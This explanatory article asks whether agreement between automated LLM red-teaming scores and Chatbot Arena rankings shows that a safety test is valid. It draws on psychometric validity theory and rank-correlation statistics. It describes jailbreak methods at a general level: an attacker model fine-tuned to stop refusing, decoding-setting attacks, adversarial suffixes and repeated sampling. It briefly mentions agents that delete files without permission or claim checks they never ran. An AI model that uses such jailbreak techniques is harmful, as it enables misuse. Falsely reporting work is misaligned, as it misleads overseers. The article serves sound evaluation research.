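# Does agreement with Chatbot Arena rankings show that an automated adversarial safety test is valid?

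## What are automated adversarial safety tests, and what does Chatbot Arena rank?

An automated adversarial safety test measures how easily hostile prompts can draw harmful answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A second language model writes the prompts, and a judge, usually a third model, decides which answers are harmful. Each model under test (the target model) gets a score, and several targets can then be ranked from safest to least safe. Practitioners often call this automated red teaming, a term from military exercises in which part of one's own side plays the enemy.

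Chatbot Arena also ranks language models, but it does so by public vote. Visitors to its website compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and choose the one they like better. The research group LMSYS started it in spring 2023, and it is now called Arena.

People who build automated safety tests need evidence that their scores measure something real. Agreement with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, might be such evidence, depending on what goes into each ranking.

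### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a set of harmful goals that a malicious or reckless user might have, such as getting help with a crime or finding a stranger's private details. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides risks into 8 broad areas and 102 specific ones within them. A model wrote prompts to fit these risks, and a selection step removed prompts that were too similar to each other or too harmless. That left 10,000 prompts in Chinese and 10,000 in English, each asking more or less plainly for something harmful.

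Yuan and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite the plain prompts as jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. An ordinary chatbot does this poorly because its own safety training leads it to refuse to write harmful prompts. They therefore took Qwen-14B-Chat, an openly available chat model, and trained it further on examples that undid this tendency to refuse. Using ten kinds of jailbreak, it added 200,000 attack prompts to the original 20,000.

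Some of these attacks create a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Others make the request in a form that safety training covered little, such as a less common language. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead sorted attacks by how the question is asked. Their categories include direct requests, hints, realistic stories, role play, questions that rest on a false premise, and moral dilemmas.

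The target model then answers. In the simplest design, every target receives the same prompts and gives one answer to each. Real users often try again after a refusal, so Zhang and colleagues also built an attacker that holds a conversation. They trained it on 38,961 dialogues in which people had tried to get harmful answers from chatbots, then ran it against each of six targets for five rounds. The average safety of the answers fell with every round for four of the targets. For the other two, it fell at first and then recovered. A conversational attacker probes deeper than a fixed list of prompts can, but its results are less comparable across targets because each follow-up prompt depends on the target's last answer.

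The judge's verdict can be a plain yes or no, as with the model Yuan and colleagues trained to label each answer safe or harmful and add an explanation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, grade single answers on a five-point scale. For the conversations, they trained a separate scoring model because having people label every answer in every round was impractical. The judge can also be a person or a simple classifier. Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into the score.

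Last, somebody has to boil the verdicts down. The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (harmful goals for which the judge says the attack succeeded) / (harmful goals tried)

If attacks on 30 of 200 goals are judged successful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. Subtracting this from 1 gives a safety score of 0.85, where higher means safer.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. Suppose that each try has a 5% chance of success, that tries are independent, and that one success is enough for the goal to count. The expected ASR is 5% with one try per goal, but with ten it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same target and attacker. An ASR therefore depends on the goals, the attacker, the number of tries and the judge as well as the target, so ASRs from different tests are not directly comparable.

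### Why laboratories automate, and what they read off the result

Cost is the main reason for automating these tests. In earlier red teaming, organised groups of people wrote the test cases by hand, which Zhang and colleagues call prohibitively expensive at scale. Yuan and colleagues sent more than 500,000 queries to 21 models. Human readers could grade a sample of the responses, but hardly all of them, and certainly not again for every new release.

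Speed matters for a related reason. Models change quickly and so do the attacks on them, and a prompt that worked on last year's model may get a flat refusal from this year's. Given a description of a new risk, an attacking model can turn out fresh prompts without waiting for experts to write them. A stored set of prompts has the opposite virtue: a laboratory can run it again on the next version of a model and see whether the number has moved. (The two pull against each other somewhat, since every refresh of the prompts breaks the comparison with older results.)

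When several models have scores from the same test, readers naturally treat the scores as a ranking. Zhang and colleagues ranked six small open models of the 2023 generation this way. They drew 24,250 questions from a pool of about 128,000, had GPT-3.5 grade the answers, and converted the grades to a scale on which 100 is safest. The overall score covers eight categories of risk, and the scores for two of them are also shown here.

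| Model | Overall | Crime and illegality | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.87 | 96.47 | 79.31 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.73 | 82.37 | 74.61 |
| Beaver-7B-v1.0 | 77.49 | 76.70 | 72.41 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.53 | 65.67 | 84.34 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 68.65 | 54.61 | 73.74 |
| Alpaca | 56.70 | 37.03 | 67.08 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the overall scores as reflecting how much safety and preference training each model had received. The models at the two ends of the table fit this interpretation well. Llama-2-7B-Chat had been through repeated rounds of training on human feedback as well as manual red teaming, while Alpaca had no safety training at all. The middle of the table fits less well, since Vicuna leads Beaver by a quarter of a point even though Beaver's developers trained it specifically for safety. Zephyr comes fourth on crime and first on misinformation,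 so its overall rank depends on how much weight each category gets. Comparing the overall safety ranking with another ranking therefore means accepting a particular weighting of the categories.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena works. A visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the site, labelled only A and B, answer side by side. The visitor can vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

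The prompts are therefore whatever visitors chose to ask. A moderation filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe, which suggests that few visitors come to attack the models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. The record of a vote doesn't include the visitor's reason, so it looks the same whether they preferred an answer because it was correct, clearer or friendlier.

To get from votes on pairs to one list, the site uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each model a single score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

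P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores make the exponent zero and the chance one half.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, with no ties. Only the gap between scores matters, so B's score can be fixed at 0. The best-fitting value of *a* is the one for which the formula gives 0.6, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If B also beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, C's score is about −0.41. The gap between A and C is then about 0.81, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if no visitor ever compared the two. With dozens of models, the calculation requires a computer, but it still finds the set of scores under which the votes cast were most probable.

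Chiang and colleagues pair closely matched models more often, because extra votes help most there, and then reweight the votes so that this does not distort the scores. Each score has a confidence interval, a range that narrows as more votes come in. In the 2024 method, a model's rank was one plus the number of rivals whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models too close to separate could share a rank. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank by score and shown the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow next to it.

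The scores on the public leaderboard are much larger than 0.41, but only because the site displays them on a different scale. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (LMArena is an earlier name of the site) explains that the operators multiply the coefficients by 400 and add 1000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess ratings.

Adding the same amount to every model's Arena score changes none of the Bradley-Terry predictions, so the scores have no fixed zero point and are meaningful only in comparison with each other. An ASR is measured against a fixed list of goals, so it would be meaningful even if only one model existed. If every developer halved its model's ASR, the Bradley-Terry scores would not necessarily change.

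### Arena since 2024

Chiang and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as it was in January 2024, when it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. It was then a university project, run mainly from UC Berkeley. The project became a company called LMArena in spring 2025 and announced on 28 January 2026 that it had shortened its name to Arena. The owner is now Arena Intelligence Inc.

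In *$100M in eight months*, a post of 29 June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and over 10 million visitors a month. The vote total is more than 300 times that of early 2024. The $100M in the title is annualised revenue. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, including laboratories whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026 (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

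The voting process has changed less than the company that runs it. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page last updated in November 2026, still describes the same steps, in which a user enters a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, votes, and then sees which models wrote them. Votes cast by people who already know the models' names do not count towards the ranking. The ranking calculation now includes "style control", which corrects for the effect of an answer's appearance, as opposed to its content.

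In March 2026 the site also began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and it has counted those votes towards the rankings since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

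Arena also has many more leaderboards than it used to, with separate rankings for text, web development, search, images, video and work as agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models by failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming checks they never performed, across 90,000 agent sessions. The index is closer to a safety measure than anything the site had offered before, but it is a separate product. Safety researchers who report agreement with Chatbot Arena normally mean the text ranking, which is based on visitors' preferences.

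A laboratory might run its attack test on twenty models, rank them by safety score, and find that the ranking nearly matches Arena's. The safety scores come from hostile prompts and a judge of harm, while Arena's ranking comes from millions of people choosing the answer they liked better to whatever they had asked. What, if anything, does this agreement prove?

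## What would make such a safety test valid?

In everyday terms, a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have argued about how to show this since the early twentieth century, because nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly and a questionnaire might measure something else. Safety testers likewise can't determine a model's resistance to misuse from its internal numbers, so they infer it from its answers to a sample of hostile prompts.

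Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described four ways of validating a test. Two of them compare its scores with a criterion, an outside measure of what the tester cares about. In a predictive study, the criterion is measured later, as when an employer checks whether applicants who did well on a block-moving test also did well in the job. In a concurrent study, the test and the criterion are measured at about the same time. Content validation needs no criterion, but the tester must show that the items fairly sample a defined set, such as the words on a spelling list. Construct validation is for cases where no criterion or set of items adequately defines the quality being measured. That quality, called the construct, is an attribute, such as anxiety or resistance to misuse, that the tester assumes underlies the scores.

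Checking safety scores against Arena's ranking is a concurrent validity study. This design is sound when everyone accepts the criterion. An employer who only wants good workers, for example, need not care why the block test identifies them. But nobody proposes defining safety by Arena's votes, so a laboratory that reports agreement with Arena still needs construct validation to show that its test measures safety.

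Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the work involved with an invented example. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they show no such relationship.) That result is enough to support a claim about sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the students who sweat may simply be the ambitious ones. In the example, further studies find that the test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. The near-zero results matter as much as the high ones, because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

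A criterion can also be no better than the test it is used to validate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine comparing a dot-counting test of "compulsive rigidity" with the ratings of a psychiatrist, who turns out to have rated an easy-going patient as rigid because he had straightened a crooked desk blotter. If the test and the ratings agree, we can fairly conclude that both reflect some common factor. Likewise, agreement between a safety test and Arena indicates a common factor but does not identify it.

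Still, a poor criterion can be a reasonable place to start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, physicists worked out why mercury expands, and people stopped using touch to judge thermometers. Arena rankings can be a similar starting point for a safety test only if Arena votes reflect safety at least roughly, as touch reflects temperature.

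### When a high correlation is bad news

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made the near-zero results a formal requirement. A new test needs convergent evidence that its scores agree with other measures of the same property. It also needs discriminant evidence that its scores do not merely repeat a measure of a different property, so a test can fail if it correlates too highly with such a measure.

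Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of "mental alertness", or general ability. The social test's sense-of-humour section correlated 0.48 with the ability test's comprehension section, but only 0.30 and 0.31 with the social test's own sections on remembering faces and recognising moods. This made what the social test measured hard to distinguish from general ability.

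Scores can also agree because two tests share a method. In one early set of ratings, teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with the quality of their voices, presumably because a rater who liked a teacher marked everything up. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to measure at least two properties by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. For an automated safety score, with general quality as the other property, their scheme gives these expectations:

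| Compare the safety score with | Same property? | Same method? | Correlation to expect if the score is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second automated safety test | Yes | Yes | High, though shared flaws could also cause it |
| Attacks and verdicts by human experts | Yes | No | High |
| An automated test of general ability | No | Yes | Lower |
| Human votes on which answer is better | No | No | Lowest |

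Arena belongs in the bottom row unless its voters reward safety. The correlation in that row should be the lowest, but it need not be zero, since developers who can afford careful safety training may also build better models. A safety score that correlates with Arena as strongly as with expert attackers' results has the same problem as the social intelligence test. A paper that reports only the correlation with Arena leaves the other three rows blank, so readers can't check for this problem.

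Campbell and Fiske separate reliability from validity by how similar the methods of measurement are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a property by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A laboratory that runs the same attacks on the same model twice and gets an attack success rate of 15% both times has shown reliability. Reliability depends partly on sample size. If a model's true rate is 20% and the test has 100 goals, chance alone will put most results between about 12% and 28%, and adding goals would narrow that range. Adding goals would not correct for a judge that labels every long answer harmful, because the same error would occur each time.

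### Validity as an argument about a use

By the 1990s the prevailing theory had combined the separate types of validity into one. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. On this view, a test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. An ASR might be good enough for a laboratory to compare two versions of its own model, but nowhere near good enough for a regulator to judge which company's product is safest.

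Messick names two threats to validity that are present in every assessment. The test may be too narrow and leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a safety test would if it contained only blunt requests in English. Something irrelevant may also affect the scores. A model that cannot decode a request hidden in a cipher, for example, will be scored as safe because it gives no harmful answer.

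Messick sorts the evidence into six aspects. With prediction listed separately, they translate into safety testing roughly as follows:

- Content: specialists confirm that the goals cover the serious misuses and leave out harmless requests.
- Response process: researchers find that the model refused because it recognised a harmful request, rather than because it misread the prompt.
- Internal structure: if the test gives one score for fraud, models that resist some of its fraud prompts tend to resist the others.
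- Generalisability: the order of the models stays much the same with a different attacker, judge or language.
- Relations to other measures: safety scores agree with experts' own attacks more closely than with scores for ability.
- Prediction: models with low ASRs before release turn up in fewer confirmed cases of misuse afterwards.
- Consequences: developers who train towards a better score do not end up with a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

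No single item on the list is compulsory, but Messick says that a correlation with one criterion is not enough to show that a test is valid. The tester needs to make an argument. In 1992, the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers write out the assumptions that lead from a score to a decision, then look for evidence on the doubtful ones. His example was a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, in which he found seven assumptions.

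A laboratory that releases a model because its attack success rate (ASR) is low relies on several assumptions. The test's goals must resemble what misusers will want, and its attacker must be about as capable as they are. The judge must recognise harmful responses. The released model must behave like the one tested, with the same instructions and filters around it. Agreement with Chatbot Arena rankings is not direct evidence for any of these assumptions.

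An argument of this kind can leave out an assumption, as Messick points out about Kane's. The placement test adds up points, so strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others, and none of the seven assumptions covers whether that is acceptable. An overall safety score also lets good results in one area make up for bad results in another, as Zephyr's uneven results on crime and misinformation showed.

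*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Both conditions are hard to meet for safety. Some models resist one kind of misuse but give way to another, which makes it doubtful that safety is a single attribute. To test the causal condition, a researcher could strengthen a model's safety training, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the score changes.

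The two views differ on how to interpret scores that agree without a causal link. Suppose rich companies produce models that are both safer and better liked. Safety scores would then agree with Arena rankings even if no voter ever noticed safety. For Messick, this agreement is one piece of evidence for validity, but a weak one because company wealth is a plausible rival explanation. Borsboom and colleagues don't include correlation in their definition of validity, so for them the agreement doesn't establish whether safety causes the test score. Their definition is clearer about what a valid test must do, but it gives a tester less help in deciding when the evidence is good enough to act on. Under either view, a laboratory needs more evidence than the correlation.

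### From the word "safety" to a number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to attack success rates. It describes a test as having four levels, with a step between each level and the next.

It begins with a loose concept, such as safety. The tester has to turn this into a threat model, a precise statement of what the test is about. A threat model contains a rule *s* for which answers count as harmful, a distribution *D* of harmful goals (which goals matter, and how much), and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model. The tester also has to say how several tries at one goal combine into a success or a failure. Together these choices define a true attack success probability, written α. For one try per goal,

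α = P(*s* = 1) for a goal drawn at random from *D*

Nobody can observe α, so the tester builds a working test that uses a list of prompts in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. Running the test gives the ASR, which estimates α as a poll estimates an election result. Each step in producing this estimate can fail.

The step from concept to threat model fails if the definition is precise but doesn't capture safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which an unsafe answer is one that contains the word "hibiscus". A test built on this rule would be almost perfectly reliable but wouldn't measure safety. In a more realistic example, most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, which some researchers now dispute.

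Turning the threat model into a working test can go wrong if the prompts don't represent the goals or the judge doesn't follow the rule. Even a test that used to work can develop these problems. For example, if a developer trains a new version of a model on data that happen to include the test's prompts, its scores are no longer comparable with the old version's, even though the test is identical. The last step, running the test, is open to more ordinary mistakes, such as using too few prompts or settings that differ from those in the threat model.

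Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates (ASRs) support a comparison if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. They found very similar comparisons in published jailbreak research.

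### Two success rates that measured different things

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

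But the two attacks got different numbers of tries. For each goal, the rival attack refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single answer from the model, while Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection gives a success rate only slightly lower than judging every answer would, so 0.89 is close to the share of goals for which at least one of the 392 answers succeeded.

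An attack that rarely works on any single try can still get a nearly perfect score if it has 392 tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore don't show whether Generation Exploitation is the stronger or the weaker attack. A fairer comparison would also give the rival 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

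Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts, taking 49 answers to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. With one try per prompt, the ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings. When a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 tries succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and even a small chance can produce a success over repeated tries.

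Repeating a prompt many times can even work about as well as using a jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods, and the best had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% on the smaller Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent that model the prompts without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with its sampling set to be very random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

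Giving every target the same number of tries makes a ranking of models fairer, but the number chosen can still change which model ranks as safest. Suppose model A always gives in on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80, while model B has a 10% chance of giving in on each try at any goal. With one try per goal, A's ASR is 20% and B's expected ASR is 10%, so B looks safer. With 49 tries, A's ASR is still 20%, but B's expected ASR is above 99%. Each ranking is correct for a different threat model. A laboratory that compares one of them with Arena's ranking has therefore already chosen a threat model, and that choice should depend on whether the attackers it worries about would try once or many times.

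### Harmful prompts that broke no policy

The study by Chu and colleagues also shows what can go wrong with the prompts. It used 160 of them, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that large AI companies forbid in their usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the test counted between 31% and 52% of the prompts as successful, depending on the model, and 80% or more in a few categories. Rates this high suggest that either the models were very unsafe or the test was flawed.

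Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

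A recurring fault was that the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. When asked whether it could produce campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 said yes and asked for details, apparently interpreting this as a marketing campaign. It refused the one prompt that was a clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this category, which OpenAI explicitly banned.

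One team made the count of one, seven and two, and others might classify some of the borderline cases differently. The count is still enough to undermine the 80% figure. The error is also systematic. If a test counts answers to harmless questions as failures, a model loses safety points for being helpful, and the ranking partly measures reluctance to answer.

When a test covers several kinds of harm, its prompts may be blunt on one subject and cunning on another. Zephyr's lower score for crime than for misinformation doesn't show that it handles crime worse, unless the two sets of prompts were matched for difficulty. Also, if a judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's, two equally safe models will get different ASRs.

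### How seldom testers make the case

Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and often found that the definition of attack success rate (ASR) was ambiguous and that the published code didn't include the calculation. Researchers seldom specified what counts as an undesirable answer, and rarely reported the judge's accuracy separately for each target model. The review's detailed examples come from well-cited papers that suited its argument, so they show that these failures occur in prominent work, but not how common they are.

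Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, came to a similar view of language models as judges after reading commonly cited papers on the subject (again without counting). Researchers had looked mostly at reliability, such as whether a judge keeps to its verdict when someone rewords the instructions slightly. The early studies that did argue for validity relied mainly on correlation with human ratings, which is the same kind of evidence that agreement with Arena provides.

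A comparison with human ratings is only as good as the ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a survey of twenty years of human evaluation, which found vague instructions and no common definitions of what people were rating. They also followed one criterion, fluency, from a well-known collection of human-rated summaries into three later papers that used models as judges. One paper kept the original definition but added irrelevant material, another used a new one, and the third gave none. The rating scales differed too, yet all three compared their judges with the same human scores.

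Bad human ratings can go unnoticed because they don't necessarily produce a low correlation. Elangovan and colleagues, cited by Chehbouni and colleagues, report that when people are very unsure how to label the answers, the measured correlation between their labels and an automated judge's can be artificially high.

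## What can a correlation between two rankings show, and what can it not?

Researchers who compare an automated score with Arena usually report a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 if both rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order counts, so a researcher can compare attack success rates with Bradley-Terry scores without putting them on a common scale. The correlation also stays the same if every model becomes more dangerous but the order doesn't change.

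### A worked example

To compute it, a researcher ranks the models on both measures, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. With *n* models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are nine invented models:

| Model | Safety rank | Arena rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
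| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| I | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/720, or 0.917. With nine models, the sum would average 120 if the two rankings were unrelated, which gives a correlation of 0, and would be 240 if one ranking reversed the other. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, reported the same correlation, 0.917, between Arena and an automated contest of general quality, also on nine models.

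Safety scores often tie, for instance when several models resist every attack. Tied models share the average of the places they occupy, so three models tied for first all get rank 2. The short formula is not exact when scores tie, so researchers instead compute an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, as *EvalBuilder* (2026) does.

Some papers report Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of models in the two rankings. The nine models above form 36 pairs, of which 32 are in the same order in both rankings and 4 are not, so tau is (32 − 4)/36, or 0.78. The agreement between the same two rankings is therefore 0.92 or 0.78, depending on the statistic, which makes fixed cut-offs for "high" agreement hard to interpret. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) also found in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that researchers use different cut-offs.

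### The margin of error with nine models

A correlation from nine models is an estimate, and another nine might have given a different one. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert ρ to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical, add and subtract a margin, and convert back. The conversion is

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

which gives 1.568 for a correlation of 0.917. The standard error of z is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.42 for nine models. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.744 and 2.392, which convert back to correlations of 0.63 and 0.98. The true agreement could be close to perfect, or it could be fairly modest.

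Even this interval is probably too narrow. The constant 1.06 comes from a 1957 paper that recommended it only for correlations below 0.8. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, simulated 20,000 samples of 20 observations with a true correlation of 0.9, and the 95% intervals calculated with 1.06 contained the true value 92.4% of the time. Replacing 1.06 with 1 + ρ²/2 raised this to 95.1%. With that correction, the interval for the nine models runs from 0.55 to 0.99, though nine is still well below the smallest sample they simulated. Their sample-size calculations show that, around a correlation of 0.9, an interval with a total width of 0.2 requires 27 models, and a width of 0.1 requires 86.

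With so few models, small differences between correlations mean very little. When Zhao and colleagues removed a step in which the judges discuss their verdicts, the correlation with Arena fell from 0.917 to 0.883. They took this as evidence that discussion helps, and it may. But with nine models, two pairs of neighbours in the ranking trading places can cause a drop of this size, by raising the sum of squared rank differences from 10 to 14.

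A correlation across only five models is even weaker evidence. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how well models converse in European languages, reports a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with Arena on five models, meaning that the two rankings ordered 8 of the 10 pairs the same way. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, and the study treats the figure as descriptive rather than significant. Perlitz and colleagues found that tau between Arena and MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers, could be anything from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. They advise using at least ten models, which is a lenient minimum judging by the intervals above.

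### Weak and strong models in one list

Including models of very different quality can produce a high correlation. Suppose a list contains five weak old models and five strong new ones, and both rankings put all the new models above all the old ones. If the two orders within each group are unrelated, Σd² averages 40 and the correlation averages 1 − 240/990, or 0.76. If one ranking reverses the other within each group, the correlation is still 0.52.

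Real benchmarks also correlate with each other. The research group Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for pairs from different subjects, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same subject. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to show higher correlations, because models released far apart in time rank in a similar order on almost any test. A safety score that correlated 0.73 with Arena would therefore look much like an ordinary ability benchmark.

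Two rankings usually agree less about models of similar quality. Perlitz and colleagues compared randomly chosen models with models next to each other in the rankings, and found less agreement about the neighbours, especially in small groups. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested automated rankings of 18 models against Arena in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. With GPT-4o as the judge, tau fell by 25 points when they kept only pairs of models within about 40 Arena points of each other. They had already dropped pairs that Arena couldn't separate, so ties in the human votes don't explain the fall.

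The same problem has affected automatic scoring of summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a machine-written summary shares with a human one. Papers that announced a better summariser reported an average gain of 0.5 ROUGE points, but for pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the score had almost no correlation with human rankings. ROUGE had seemed to agree with human rankings mainly because researchers tested it on pairs of systems that were easy to rank.

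A laboratory choosing between two versions of its own model, or a customer choosing between two current products, is comparing models that are hard to rank because they are close. Both need the correlation among close competitors, and a correlation across a list running from Alpaca to this year's best model cannot replace it.

### Families of models and choices of settings

The interval formula assumes that each model is an independent observation. But models from one developer often share training data, safety methods and sometimes an underlying model, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than an unrelated one would. Suppose that five unrelated models give a correlation of 0.90. The 1957 formula gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. If a near-copy of each model is added, ranked next to its original in both rankings, the correlation is still about 0.90. But the interval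 for ten models narrows to 0.61 to 0.98, even though the copies added almost no evidence.

Zhao and colleagues later extended their comparison from nine models to 15 and got a correlation of 0.921. Four of the six new models came from families already on the list (GPT, Claude, Qwen and Llama), so they add less independent evidence than six unrelated models would. A researcher can check how much the correlation depends on any one family by dropping each family in turn and recalculating it.

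Before computing a correlation, researchers also have to choose the prompts, the judge, the way of combining its verdicts, the models, and the version and date of the Arena ranking. Gao and colleagues published results for a grid of such choices. For the same 18 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena ranged from −0.13 to 0.96. Much, but not all, of that range came from using weak models as judges. With Llama 3.1 70B judging answers to the same prompts, the correlation was 0.18 using the median of its grades for single answers and 0.90 using its comparisons of pairs of answers.

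A team that tries several settings and publishes only the best result will overstate the agreement, even unintentionally. If the true correlation is 0.8, a single comparison of nine models will show a correlation of 0.917 or higher about 14% of the time. The best of ten independent comparisons will do so nearly 80% of the time. Real settings share models and prompts, so they aren't independent, and the best result overstates the agreement by less. A team can avoid this problem by fixing the settings in advance or by publishing the results for every setting, as Gao and colleagues did.

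The correlation also depends on which ranking a test is compared with. In the data that Perlitz and colleagues collected, AlpacaEval, an automated test of general helpfulness, had a tau of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Either would have seemed a reasonable choice for checking AlpacaEval.

### How noise lowers the figure

Random error in either measure usually pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out by how much in 1904:

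observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the correlation each measure would have with a repeat of itself. The formula is for scores and is only approximate for ranks.

Suppose again that a safety test has 100 goals and that the models' attack success rates are around 20%, so each measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is 10²/(10² + 4²), or 0.86. If Arena is free of noise and the true correlation is 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.84. If the models are closer together, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability drops to 0.5 and the observed correlation to 0.64. Noise is therefore one reason that agreement falls when models are close together.

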